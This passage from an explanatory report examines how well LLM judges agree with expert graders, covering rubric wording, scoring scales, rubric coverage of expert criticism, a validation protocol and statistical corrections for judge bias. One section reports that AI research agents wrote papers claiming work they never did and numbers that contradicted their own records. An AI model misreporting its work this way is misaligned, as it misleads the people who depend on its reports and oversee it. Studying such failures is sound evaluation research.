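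Badawi and colleagues suggest that rating safety and relevance may require expertise that the judges lack. For safety, the judges' disagreement with the experts could also be due to the models' similar scores. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models all fell between 4.46 and 4.96, so small errors could easily change the models' order. This explanation fits relevance less well, because the experts' scores for relevance and for understanding the user's feelings both spanned about 0.8 points, yet all four judges were more consistent with the experts on understanding.

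Averages over 1,000 conversations can also look accurate when ratings of individual replies are not. Claude's consistency on informativeness was 0.92 and its average bias was only −0.10, but its mean squared error was 0.829. The square root of that is 0.91, so a typical rating differed from the experts' by almost a full point on a five-point scale.

Instructions can also make a judge stricter. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and used a copy of the original model as the judge. For each rubric item, the judge checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws and being efficient in cost and effort. An item counts as satisfied only if the judge finds no violations.

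Such a rule keeps vague plans from passing just because they mention the right topic, but it also gives the judge more chances to fail a good item by mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly reports a violation of each of the seven guidelines 5% of the time, and these mistakes are independent. A flawless item would then pass only 70% of the time (0.95^7 ≈ 0.70), compared with 95% if there were a single guideline.

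### Missing knowledge or a different standard?

Liu and colleagues examined why three judges chose the wrong report. They sorted 52 of the failures by hand, then had a language model sort all of them.

| Reason for the failure | 52 cases sorted by hand | All cases sorted by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Used criteria that differed from the rubric | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| Lacked or misunderstood a fact | 7.7% | 12.1% |
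| Overlooked missing or invented sources | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| Took structure or length for quality | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| Other | 13.5% | 12.1% |

The model's labels matched the researchers' on about 87% of the cases sorted by hand, compared with the 63.5% it would have matched by labelling every case as a difference from the rubric.

Only four of the 52 failures came from a missing or misunderstood fact. That share may be too low, because the researchers chose cases that at least two judges got wrong, and a gap in one judge's knowledge is less likely to mislead a second judge. The share also depends on the subject. Missing facts and poor sourcing together accounted for more than 30% of the failures on English-language questions about scientific research, but less than 10% on the mostly general questions in the Chinese-language set.

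The largest group of disagreements is about what matters. For the reports on small language models, all three judges preferred Perplexity's for its recent sources and experimental results. The rubric favoured the other report by 10 points to 6 because it gave six points for explaining why distillation works better. Without them, Perplexity's report would have won by 6 to 4. The judges had never seen the rubric, so this is little evidence that they didn't understand the subject. Even the annotators' rankings agreed only 63% of the time before they discussed their differences.

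A developer can test for missing knowledge by giving the judge the relevant fact and having it score the answer again. If the score doesn't change, the judge either can't apply the fact or gives it little weight. GPT-4o's marks in the Polish exam are an example, since it had the correct legal analysis from the start. In the Thai bar exam, the three main LLM judges all identified the section of law missing from the essay and still gave it a middling score.

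But knowing how much a fact matters is also part of a specialist's knowledge. Giving an LLM judge the text of a law doesn't give it a lawyer's sense of which provision decides the case. The best evidence that a judge lacks this knowledge would be specialists independently giving an omission the same weight and the judge giving it a different one. The Thai examiners disagreed with one another about the missing section, so there was no single professional standard to compare the judges with. The Polish committee gave one joint mark, which doesn't show how much its members would have differed on their own.

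### Which misses have stronger judges reduced?

Larger judges are better at checking numbers and technical terms, at least in one industrial setting. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* compares judges of different sizes on sentences that AI models generate from sensor data for daily oil-drilling reports. Larger judges were more consistent, while smaller ones failed to track requirements for numbers and terminology, even when they scored several criteria separately. Reliability still depended heavily on how the instructions were worded and how the scores were combined.

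Changing the judge can also remove errors specific to one model. More than 80% of the factual errors that Liu and colleagues found came from Qwen3-235B, and about 80% of the errors over structure and length came from DeepSeek-V3. But all three judges departed from the rubric, the most common failure, at about the same rate, so replacing one with another would not have helped with that.

The material a judge receives may matter more than how powerful the judge is. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges on seven public benchmarks and varied the material they received. Changing the material made more difference than changing the judge, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The researchers also had an AI system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that wasn't given the material the answers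 had to follow. The revised answers were worse than the originals on instruction-following and question-answering tasks, and on instruction-following tasks they got worse with every round.

Evidence on criteria that need professional knowledge is less encouraging. Tkachenko and colleagues found that newer judges agreed with ProfBench's experts no better than GPT-5 mini did, even though newer models did very well on the more factual criteria that Peng and colleagues tested. None of the comparisons with experts on legal argument, novelty or empathy used a judge from late 2026.

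The strongest models of late 2026 probably have fewer gaps in their knowledge than those judges did. GPT-6 Astra's answers to the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* even exposed errors in the experts' own solutions. But solving a well-defined problem is different from deciding how many points a long answer should lose for an omission, and Astra's result doesn't show whether it would make that decision as a specialist does.

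## How does the rubric shape agreement, and what can it leave out?

The wording and layout of a rubric can change how closely an LLM judge agrees with people, even when the judge and the answers stay the same. But agreement on a rubric's criteria covers only what those criteria mention. When scientists criticized AI-written papers that followed up on their own work, a judge with a detailed rubric matched all their judgements about whether a paper had met its goal, but captured only about half of their criticisms of scientific quality.

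### One overall score or many separate marks?

A developer can ask the judge for one score on the whole rubric, or have it mark the parts separately and combine the results. The RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five grading methods on four benchmarks that experts had already scored. It used five judge models from 2024 and 2025, none of them reasoning models.

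The simplest method puts the instructions, scoring scale and answer in a single prompt. Two others split the rubric. If the rubric already lists separate requirements, the judge marks each in its own prompt and a program adds up the marks. If it describes good and bad answers in general terms, another language model first breaks it into weighted subcriteria, a process Dev and colleagues call criteria decomposition. The last two methods rewrite the judge's instructions, either in one step or by trying many versions on artificial examples.

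The table gives the mean absolute error as a share of the scoring scale, averaged over the five judges.

| What the judges scored | How the rubric was split | Error with whole rubric | Error with split rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Subcriteria from a language model | 12.9% | 15.6% |
| AI responses to harmful requests | Subcriteria from a language model | 11.9% | 25.7% |
| Long biology answers | The rubric's own items | 16.8% | 14.6% |
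| AI agents' attempts to order DNA | The rubric's own items | 5.8% | 9.2% |

Dev and colleagues recommend a single rubric as the default. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria (criteria decomposition) did worse for every judge on both benchmarks where they tried it. Their headline result is that these judges, using a single rubric, had an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than weaker judges that also used a single rubric. That result doesn't measure how much a developer gains by keeping the rubric whole.

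The losses from decomposition may also reflect those two benchmarks more than decomposition in general. The experts gave each essay one overall score, and a weighted sum of subcriteria can differ from that score even if every part is marked correctly. For the harmful requests, three people each decided whether the AI had carried out the harmful behaviour, and the benchmark score combined their decisions. Partial credit on nine subcriteria probably pulled many of the judges' scores towards the middle of the scale.

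The biology benchmark is the closest of the four to open-ended research answers. Three biologists with doctorates scored 48 answers using a different list of up to 22 items for each question. Marking the items separately reduced the error for the three weaker judges, in one case from 26% to 16%, but increased it by about two points for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt. With only 48 answers, though, most of these differences could be due to chance.

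The best argument for scoring criteria separately is that it shows where a judge and an expert disagree, which a total score doesn't. The judge may not need a separate prompt for each criterion, but combining them in one prompt can lower its agreement with people. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B answered yes/no questions about how well AI responses followed instructions. When the judges answered all the questions about a response at once, their rank correlation with people was 0.17. When they answered each question separately, it rose to 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for Llama, because they answered "yes" less readily.

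When GPT-4o marked school essays, using a separate prompt for each criterion significantly improved its agreement with people on six of 13 criteria and significantly reduced it on four. Peng and colleagues found similarly small, mixed effects for newer judges on research reports. A developer therefore has to test whether combining criteria in one prompt reduces a particular judge's agreement with people on a particular task.

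Separate marks also add little if a judge bases them all on the same general impression. In Huynh and colleagues' essay data, people's scores for the whole essay and for its parts had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.68. For GPT-4o, with examples added to the rubric, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.88. Huynh and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's higher correlation as a consistent understanding of essay quality. It could equally mean that GPT-4o doesn't distinguish the criteria as well as people do. However, different people scored the whole essays and the parts, which would lower the human correlation.

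### Wording and examples

Having a language model polish a rubric can make it much worse. In Dev and colleagues' comparison, a one-step rewrite raised the average error on responses to harmful requests from 12% to 45%, but barely changed the error on essays. Repeated rewriting, guided by artificial examples, doubled the essay error to 26%, and Dev and colleagues suspect this was because the instructions became too closely tailored to those examples. Sharma and colleagues also found that expanding their criteria with a model reduced agreement, while short examples increased it slightly.

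Adding detail to a rubric can help one judge more than another. Huynh and colleagues added background information and three example essays, one good, one average and one poor, to rubrics for individual essay criteria. This raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 criteria, by up to 0.11. For Llama, agreement rose on five criteria and fell on seven. A developer who replaces the judge therefore can't assume that a rubric tuned for the old one will work as well with the new one.

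### The rating scale

The scale's numerical range also matters, though usually less. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Both people and models could use fractions, so a rater could express the same opinion as 3.5 out of 5 or 7 out of 10.

Li and colleagues compared the students' average scores with the judges' using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one set is consistently higher. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on the 0–100 scale and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale.

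The differences between tasks were larger than the differences between these averages. On the 0–5 scale, the correlation was 0.91 for rating how similar two sentences are, but only 0.52 for rating answers to open-ended questions in MT-Bench. MT-Bench was the only benchmark where the 0–10 scale had the highest correlation, at 0.57. With 25 items per benchmark, that difference is too small to show which scale is better for open-ended answers.

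Changing the scale also changed the judges' scores in ways that converting them to a common scale didn't remove. After conversion, the intraclass correlation between each judge's three sets of scores averaged 0.74 for MT-Bench answers, compared with 0.96 for moral questions. Scores for open-ended answers are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different scales. This applies mainly to overall ratings. A benchmark like FrontierScience adds up points for specific criteria, which leaves the judge less freedom in how it uses the scale.

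### Clearer to the judges, but no closer to people

If several LLM judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. Rewriting the criteria on which judges disagree most might therefore improve a rubric without paying people to score anything. Han and Kim (2026) tested this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Han and Kim first split each rubric into small criteria and had the judges mark a sample of items. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria with the most disagreement, using the disputed items and the judges' reasons. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of randomly chosen criteria from the rest of the rubric, because almost any added explanation or example might increase agreement. Han and Kim used human scores only to evaluate the results.

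| Items scored | Change in agreement among judges (alpha) | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 (Kendall's tau) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 | −0.023 (Macro-F1) |
| Everyday dialogue | +0.027 | +0.005 (Spearman correlation) |

Only the first gain in agreement among the judges met the standard that Han and Kim set in advance. Rewriting the randomly chosen criteria produced almost none of that gain, so targeting the disputed ones made the judges more consistent on news summaries. But it didn't bring them closer to the experts who rated the summaries. The 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement with the experts, −0.037 to +0.021, allows for a small improvement at most.

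None of the three datasets contains long research answers, but the estuary example shows how the same thing could happen with them. One criterion required a test that separates the effect of nutrients from that of layering. Suppose judges disagree about whether comparing wet and dry years meets this criterion, and an editor rewrites it as "proposes a comparison between periods with different nutrient supplies". Every judge can now mark the criterion as met, but the expert still wouldn't.

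The procedure would also leave alone any criterion that all the judges misread in the same way.

### What the criteria don't cover

Agreement between a judge and an expert on every criterion shows only that they applied the rubric in the same way. The estuary rubric has no criterion for considering other sources of nutrients, so an answer that blames farms and ignores a large sewage works nearby could earn all ten points from both. Yet the expert might mention the sewage works first if asked what was wrong with the answer.

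Researchers can find such gaps by asking experts to criticize answers freely and then checking the criticisms against the rubric. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI-written scientific papers. Its benchmark has 15 open research problems from ten scientists in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each problem, a scientist chose a paper they had co-written, proposed an unpublished follow-up and explained what a good follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 drafted a task description and rubrics from this material, and the scientists made 112 edits in total to correct them.

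Nine AI agents attempted every problem, and GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 resulting papers along with their code and records. None met all the conditions. The judge found that 114 failed the honesty checks, for example by reporting work the agents had never done or numbers that contradicted the agents' records.

To test the grading, Lee and colleagues gave each original paper's author three of the AI-written follow-ups, without saying which agent wrote each one. They asked whether each follow-up met its goal, what major weaknesses a reviewer would point out, and whether it came near the original paper's scientific quality or impact. They then split the authors' responses into separate points and calculated two measures.

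rubric coverage = points that at least one criterion addresses / all points the experts made

matching = covered points on which the judge agrees with the expert / covered points

The judge captures an expert's criticism only if a criterion in the rubric addresses it and the judge agrees with the expert. The share captured is therefore coverage (the share of criticisms that a criterion addresses) times matching (the share of those on which the judge agrees with the expert). For scientific quality, that is 0.753 × 0.636 = 0.48.

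| Question to the expert | Points made | Covered | Covered and matched | Coverage | Matching | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet its goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Is it near the original's quality or impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

Of the 38 points about quality that the grading missed, 18 had no relevant criterion, and 20 had one on which the judge disagreed with the expert. Among the missed major weaknesses, 8 had no relevant criterion, and the judge and expert disagreed on the other 21. Adding criteria to the rubrics could therefore recover fewer than half of the missed points. Recovering the rest would require the judge to apply the existing criteria more as the experts would.

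One expert complained that the papers "do not tell a story" and don't guide the reader through the findings. Lee and colleagues doubt that any rubric item could test this well. Another expert criticized a follow-up about modelling the forces between atoms because it summarized earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. Two criteria addressed this point, and the judge confidently gave the paper credit on both because it compared its method with several earlier ones. The expert didn't dispute that the paper made these comparisons, but objected that they didn't explain why the method took the form it did.

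### How far to trust the coverage figures

The figures for scientific quality are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 52% to 100% for coverage and 50% to 80% for matching. The percentages above count every criticism equally. When Lee and colleagues calculated a percentage for each paper and averaged those, coverage was 89% and matching 69%. Coverage is higher this way because the criticisms the rubrics missed were concentrated in papers that experts criticized many times.

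The scientists who criticized the papers had set the conditions and corrected the rubrics, so the rubrics already reflected much of what they cared about. A specialist who had no part in writing the rubrics would probably raise more points that the rubrics don't cover.

The perfect agreement on meeting the goal also calls for some caution, because with 41 judgements the true rate could be as low as 91%. None of the 135 papers met every condition, so the experts' judgements may have been mostly negative. In that case, a judge that failed every paper would have matched most of the experts' judgements.

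Matching has a similar weakness for the other two questions. It measures how many of the experts' criticisms the judge shares, but doesn't count faults the judge reports that an expert would dismiss. A judge that marked every criterion as unmet could match every criticism the criteria cover. A full test would also have to check whether the experts accept the judge's objections.

Even so, the pattern across the three questions supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the rubrics are useful for checking a scientist's stated conditions, but that judging scientific merit still requires an expert. Their reported coverage also provides an estimate of how much specialist criticism never reaches the judge, which agreement on criteria can't provide.

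### Repeated grading with the same rubric

A rubric can also make the final result less stable than the individual marks. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 papers four times.

| Share with the same result in all four runs | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Marks on criteria for the research goal | 89.7% | 94.9% |
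| Marks on criteria for honesty | 87.6% | 92.7% |

Claude was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on individual criteria but much less consistent on the overall grade. Claude gave 30 of the 52 papers the same grade each time, while GPT-6 Astra did so for 45. This is because a paper has to meet every criterion to pass a stage. One changed mark can therefore reverse the decision on a paper that meets all the other criteria, but it makes no difference to a paper that already fails several. Claude's inconsistencies seem to have fallen more often on criteria that decided the result.

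GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent about whether papers passed both the honesty and completeness checks, because it ruled every time that none of the 52 did. Lee and colleagues chose it as their judge and combined its four runs by majority vote. Majority voting makes the published grades more repeatable, but it can't correct an error the judge makes in every run.

### What experts' preferences can validate

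Asking experts for detailed criticisms takes a lot of time, so many researchers instead ask them which of two reports they prefer and check whether the judge scores that report higher. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined what this comparison can establish.

The study used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of long answers to computer science questions. Its score averages four measures: how many expected points a report covers, how much of the report is relevant, how many claims the citations fully support, and how many citations support the claims they accompany. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Five experts, four with doctorates, ranked reports from six AI systems, and their rankings produced 600 comparisons between pairs of reports.

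Two experts gave the same verdict on a pair 55.0% of the time, and the benchmark's scores matched an expert's verdict 51.6% of the time. These figures are low partly because experts could declare a tie, which counted as disagreement if the other expert had a preference. Hwang and colleagues report that half credit in such cases raises agreement between experts to 82.9%, but even half credit for every disagreement would raise it to only 77.5%. Several of the six systems were also similar in quality, and agreement was much higher when Hwang and colleagues compared only a strong, an average and a weak one. Such percentages are therefore hard to compare between studies.

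The benchmark agreed with the experts more closely when ranking systems than when ranking individual reports, with a Kendall's tau of 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for reports. Without ties, a tau of 0.40 means that 70% of pairs of systems are in the same order. The tau for systems rose to 0.70 when Hwang and colleagues removed Elicit, whose reports the experts ranked lower than the benchmark did. They suspect that their own reformatting made Elicit's reports less appealing. That may be right, but they removed Elicit after finding the disagreement, so the higher figure is weaker evidence.

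Experts' overall preferences were a poor test of the four separate measures. The table compares the judge's scores on two of these measures with experts' overall preferences, then with the experts' own ratings of the same qualities. These experts worked on questions in or near their own fields.

| Judge's measure | Agreement with overall preference | Agreement with ratings of the same quality |
|---|---|---|
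| Covers the expected points | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Stays relevant | 31.7% | 43.3% |

In the direct comparison, the judge and the experts often agreed about coverage, but coverage didn't determine which report the experts preferred. A developer who had only the preferences might wrongly conclude that the coverage measure was useless.

The experts also valued different things. One expert's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended more on how well citations supported the claims. An equally weighted average of the four measures may therefore not represent any expert's view of a good report. Hwang and colleagues repeated the overall comparison with other judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but agreement remained between 51% and 57%.

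### General researchers and close specialists

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether deeper expertise changes the result. On questions in or near the experts' fields, the judge's overall score matched their preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs. On questions the experts wrote themselves, about topics they knew intimately, it matched on 57.3% of 75 pairs. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge is more like a general researcher than a specialist in the topic.

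That is plausible and fits the earlier finding by Szymanski and colleagues that a judge agreed more with lay users than with specialists. But with so few pairs, a gap of eight points could easily arise by chance. The questions, one of the AI systems and one of the experts also differed between the two groups. On relevance alone, the judge agreed more often with the close specialists (54.7% compared with 43.3%).

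The two groups did respond differently when Hwang and colleagues showed them the judge's reasons for disagreeing about relevance. Experts more often switched to the judge's answer on questions near their field, and more often called the difference a matter of opinion on their own questions. In both groups, they insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Score reviews may therefore depend on how well the reviewers know the exact topic, even if all are experts in the wider field.

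### Rubrics based on older answers

A rubric may also fit some AI systems better than others. Researchers often write criteria after looking at sample answers, so the criteria tend to reflect the strengths and faults of those samples. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in a benchmark of questions people had asked a climate chatbot.

Climate researchers, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, and a smaller group of climate educators wrote answers with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two groups then compared these "hybrid" answers with one another and with answers from the model alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the answers and preferences into a rubric for each question, and six senior academics corrected the rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as the judge, comparing pairs of answers drawn from six newer or similar models and the best hybrid answers.

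When Huebscher and colleagues removed the question-specific rubrics, the top half of the ranking didn't change, but in the bottom half Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 overtook the hybrid answers. Huebscher and colleagues conclude that the rubrics mainly help distinguish answers like those used to write them, and that "rubrics are far from complete".

The unchanged top half doesn't prove that the rubrics were incomplete, because the judge's general guidelines may have been enough to separate the stronger models. The fall of the hybrid answers is more informative, because the rubrics came from answers of that kind. It suggests that the rubrics had given them an advantage, although the rubrics may instead have rewarded real strengths that the judge missed without them.

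The rubrics also seem to have made the judge less strict about evidence. Its general instructions were to disregard claims without references, but with a rubric it often gave high marks to unsupported claims that matched the expected content. It followed the instruction more closely when it had no rubric. Huebscher and colleagues describe this as a trend in the judge's explanations but don't measure it. If it is common, a detailed list of expected facts can weaken a requirement that applies to the whole answer. This is a serious risk for research answers, since about a quarter of the web addresses that OpenAI's o3 cited in CLINB didn't exist.

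### Experts who are used to one model

In CLINB, the climate researchers compared answers from the top five sources, and their ranking differed greatly from the judge's. The senior academics then compared 72 pairs chosen from cases where the researchers and the judge had disagreed. The table shows Elo ratings, which are higher for answers that win more comparisons. Only the order within each column matters here.

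| Source of the answers | LLM judge | Climate researchers | Senior academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1150 | 906 | 1040 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 | 1115 | 1149 |
| o3 | 1018 | 950 | 959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 1015 | 943 |
| Hybrid answers | 945 | 1015 | 910 |

The judge ranked GPT-5 first, but the climate researchers ranked it last. The senior academics' ranking matches the judge's except that the top two are reversed, though their order is uncertain because their ratings have margins of error of more than 100 points. The academics had also corrected the rubrics that the judge used. Those rubrics don't explain GPT-5's high position, however, because the top of the judge's ranking was the same without them.

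Huebscher and colleagues attribute the climate researchers' preferences to familiarity. The researchers had worked with Gemini's answers earlier in the project and may have grown used to its style. GPT-5's answers were terser and contained more mathematical notation.

This explanation is reasonable but untested. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 provided no images, and the climate researchers valued images more than the senior academics did. To separate the two, Huebscher and colleagues would need a second group of climate researchers with similar training but no previous exposure to Gemini's answers to compare the same pairs.

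## How should a study of judge–expert agreement be designed and its result used?

A study of an LLM judge has to start from how people will use its scores, because a judge can be accurate enough to rank AI systems but not to decide whether one answer passes. Experts need to score answers without seeing the judge's scores, and the final test needs answers that nobody used to tune the judge. Researchers can also use the expert scores to correct the judge's averages, although one common correction is unreliable when the experts have found few failures.

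### A protocol in six steps

Suppose a team wants to publish the average scores of five AI systems on a ten-point research benchmark.

1. Before anyone scores an answer, the team decides how much error it can accept. For published averages, it might allow a mean signed error of 0.3 points for each system. If it wanted to certify individual answers, it would limit the share of wrong passes instead. A team that sets the limit after seeing the results can easily settle on whatever the judge happened to achieve.

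2. The team draws answers at random from every system, every field and every part of the score range. A sample of mostly good answers contains few failures, which are what judges often miss. To measure the share of failures that the judge catches to within ten percentage points, the team needs up to about 100 unmet criteria. If it samples some groups more heavily than others, it has to weight the results back to their real proportions.

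3. At least two experts in the relevant field score each answer independently. They use the judge's rubric, but see neither its scores nor the names of the systems. The team keeps these original scores even if the experts later settle their differences, because it needs them to calculate expert–expert agreement. The alternative annotator test requires a third expert.

4. The team takes a fresh sample of answers and shows experts the judge's scores for a random half of it. Each expert scores answers from both halves, so that one unusually strict expert doesn't distort the comparison.

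5. For every score they see, the experts record whether they confirm or change it. For each change, they also record the size, the direction and the reason. If the criterion was ambiguous, the team needs to fix the rubric, whereas a judge that lacked a fact may need more reference material.

6. The team tests the final judge on new expert-scored answers, and tests it again whenever the judge, the rubric or the systems change.

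The fourth step measures how much seeing the judge's scores reduces experts' disagreement with it, which an adjustment rate can't show by itself. Suppose each half has 100 answers, and experts disagree with the judge on 25 when its scores are hidden and change 5 when they can see them. Seeing the scores would then have reduced disagreement by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 30. Smaller effects need much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in disagreement from 10% to 5%, the team would need about 430 answers in each half.

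This comparison doesn't show whether the judge's scores misled the experts or helped them. To find out, the team can take each answer on which the judge and the unaided experts disagreed and ask another expert to choose between the two scores, without saying which came from the judge.

Teams that skip the fourth step should at least hide the judge's scores from the experts throughout. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls the human labels towards the judge's, but no group labelled without seeing the verdict, so the size of the effect is unknown.

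### Why 500 criteria may count as 147

Marks on the same answer are not independent. If a judge misunderstands the method in one answer, it may get several criteria wrong at once, so 25 criteria from one answer say less about the judge than 25 criteria from different answers. Statisticians call this clustering, and measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (criteria per answer − 1) × within-answer correlation

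The correlation measures how much more alike results are within an answer than between answers. With 25 criteria per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. A study of 20 answers has 500 criteria, but they provide only as much information as about 147 independent criteria (500/3.4). If the judge and the expert agree on 90% of the 500, the 95% margin of error is about ±4.9 percentage points, rather than the ±2.6 that 500 independent criteria would give.

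Longer rubrics add little information. At this correlation, the marks on one answer are never worth more than ten independent marks, however many criteria the experts mark. If the experts instead marked five randomly chosen criteria on each of 100 answers, the same 500 marks would be worth about 357 independent ones, but the experts would have to read five times as many answers.

Even a tiny correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For one pair of closely ranked models, the correlation within subjects was only 0.0002, but the design effect was 1.19 because each subject averages about 860 questions.

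A team can use a cluster bootstrap to account for clustering without estimating the correlation. It draws whole answers at random from its sample, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample. It keeps every criterion of each answer drawn, recalculates the agreement statistic, and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval. The method also works for kappa and Macro-F1, but with as few as 20 answers the interval is rough and often too narrow.

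Several systems usually answer the same question, so the question may be the right unit to resample. The unit is easy to get wrong. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive judges are to prompt wording, has 250 factuality items that come from only 125 source records. An earlier version of its analysis treated all 250 items as independent. Resampling the records instead didn't change the paper's conclusions, but the researchers couldn't have assumed that beforehand.

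### Testing the judge on answers that didn't shape it

Developers often adjust a judge's prompt until its scores match the experts' scores, so the final agreement is partly luck. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on 100 criteria each, and every prompt would agree with experts 80% of the time in the long run. If the prompts' results vary independently, the best of the ten will agree with experts on about 86% of the criteria. Prompts tested on the same criteria tend to score high or low together, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the developer can only find out how much smaller by testing the chosen prompt on new criteria.

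*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) reports a judge's agreement with experts without this test. Its 450 questions cover digital privacy, safety and security, and each has its own rubric. Researchers with more than ten years' experience in the subject scored one AI answer per question. They then ran the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on random subsets of the questions, read its explanations, and rewrote its instructions where it disagreed with the researchers' scores. They repeated this until the correlation between the judge's scores and their own stopped improving.

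The final correlation was 0.85 overall, 0.96 for factual criteria and 0.78 for delivery, which covers qualities such as tone and relevance. Meiklejohn and colleagues don't describe any held-out answers, so these figures appear to come from the same expert scores that guided the tuning.

The inflation is probably small because they adjusted a short prompt by hand. Most of their changes concerned the delivery criteria, so the 0.96 for factual criteria is less likely to be inflated than the 0.78. A bigger problem is that the experts scored answers by six 2025 models, while the judge then scored 40,500 answers by 18 models, several of them newer.

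Correlation is also the wrong statistic for checking one of HelpBench's main findings, that 14% of answers scored below 65%. That share depends on the judge's mean signed error, and correlation ignores a constant bias. Meiklejohn and colleagues have published their expert scores, so other researchers can calculate this error, but a clean test would need experts to score new answers.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes a better design. The researchers labelled 540 cases for tuning the prompt and 108 for testing it, without seeing the judge's initial scores or the names of the models. But they compared five judge set-ups on both samples before choosing one. If the results on the test cases influenced that choice, the chosen set-up's agreement figure is also slightly too high. A strict test would need a third sample, used only once.

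A judge can also score well on a new test while missing the errors it is meant to catch. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) followed good practice by rechecking its judge on newer models, and added 21 responses when one of those models changed during the study. But on one of the qualities in the main sample of 105 responses, the judge agreed with the researchers on 102 and missed all three inaccuracies they had found. The paper reports those misses alongside the 97% agreement, and every validation study should do the same.

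### Correcting an average with expert scores

A biased judge can still be useful if experts measure its bias. The simplest correction is the difference estimator:

corrected mean = judge's mean over all answers + mean of (expert score − judge's score) on a random subset

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 answers from one system and gives them 6.8 on average. Experts score a random 100 of them, and their scores average 0.5 points below the judge's scores for the same answers. The corrected mean is 6.8 − 0.5 = 6.3.

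In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this method prediction-powered inference. They prove that its estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is, if the answers that experts score are a random sample. It fails if experts score only suspicious answers. It also requires experts to score independently of the judge, because anchoring on the judge's scores would shrink the measured gap between judge and experts and leave most of the judge's bias in the estimate.

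A bad judge makes the estimate less precise. If the gaps between the expert and the judge have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error in the example is about ±0.3. Using only the experts' 100 scores would give about ±0.4 if those scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The judge therefore helps only if the gaps vary less than the experts' scores. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight that falls towards zero as the judge gets worse.

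For the team's first decision, these margins mean that experts have to score roughly 100 answers from each of five systems, or 500 in all, to correct each system's score to within about 0.3 points.

### Correcting for missed failures

The other common correction uses two error rates. A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly met criteria that it marks as met, and its specificity is the share of truly unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

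corrected share met = (observed share met + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier table of 200 criteria, sensitivity is 178/180, or 0.989, and specificity is 8/20, or 0.40. The judge marked 95% of the criteria as met.

(0.95 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.989 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.389 = 0.90

This necessarily recovers the expert's 90% because the error rates come from the same table. Now suppose the judge marks 80% of another system's criteria as met.

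(0.80 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.389 = 0.20 / 0.389 = 0.51

The gap between the two systems grows from 15 percentage points to 39. This is correct if the judge misses 60% of failures in both systems, because a weaker system has more failures to miss. But the 51% is sensitive to small errors because its denominator, Youden's J, is only 0.389. An error of one point in the numerator changes the result by 2.6 points. Specificity was also estimated from only 20 unmet criteria. The table shows how the result would change if the judge had caught two fewer or two more of them.

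| Failures caught, out of 20 | Corrected share when 95% is observed | Corrected share when 80% is observed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 87% | 35% |
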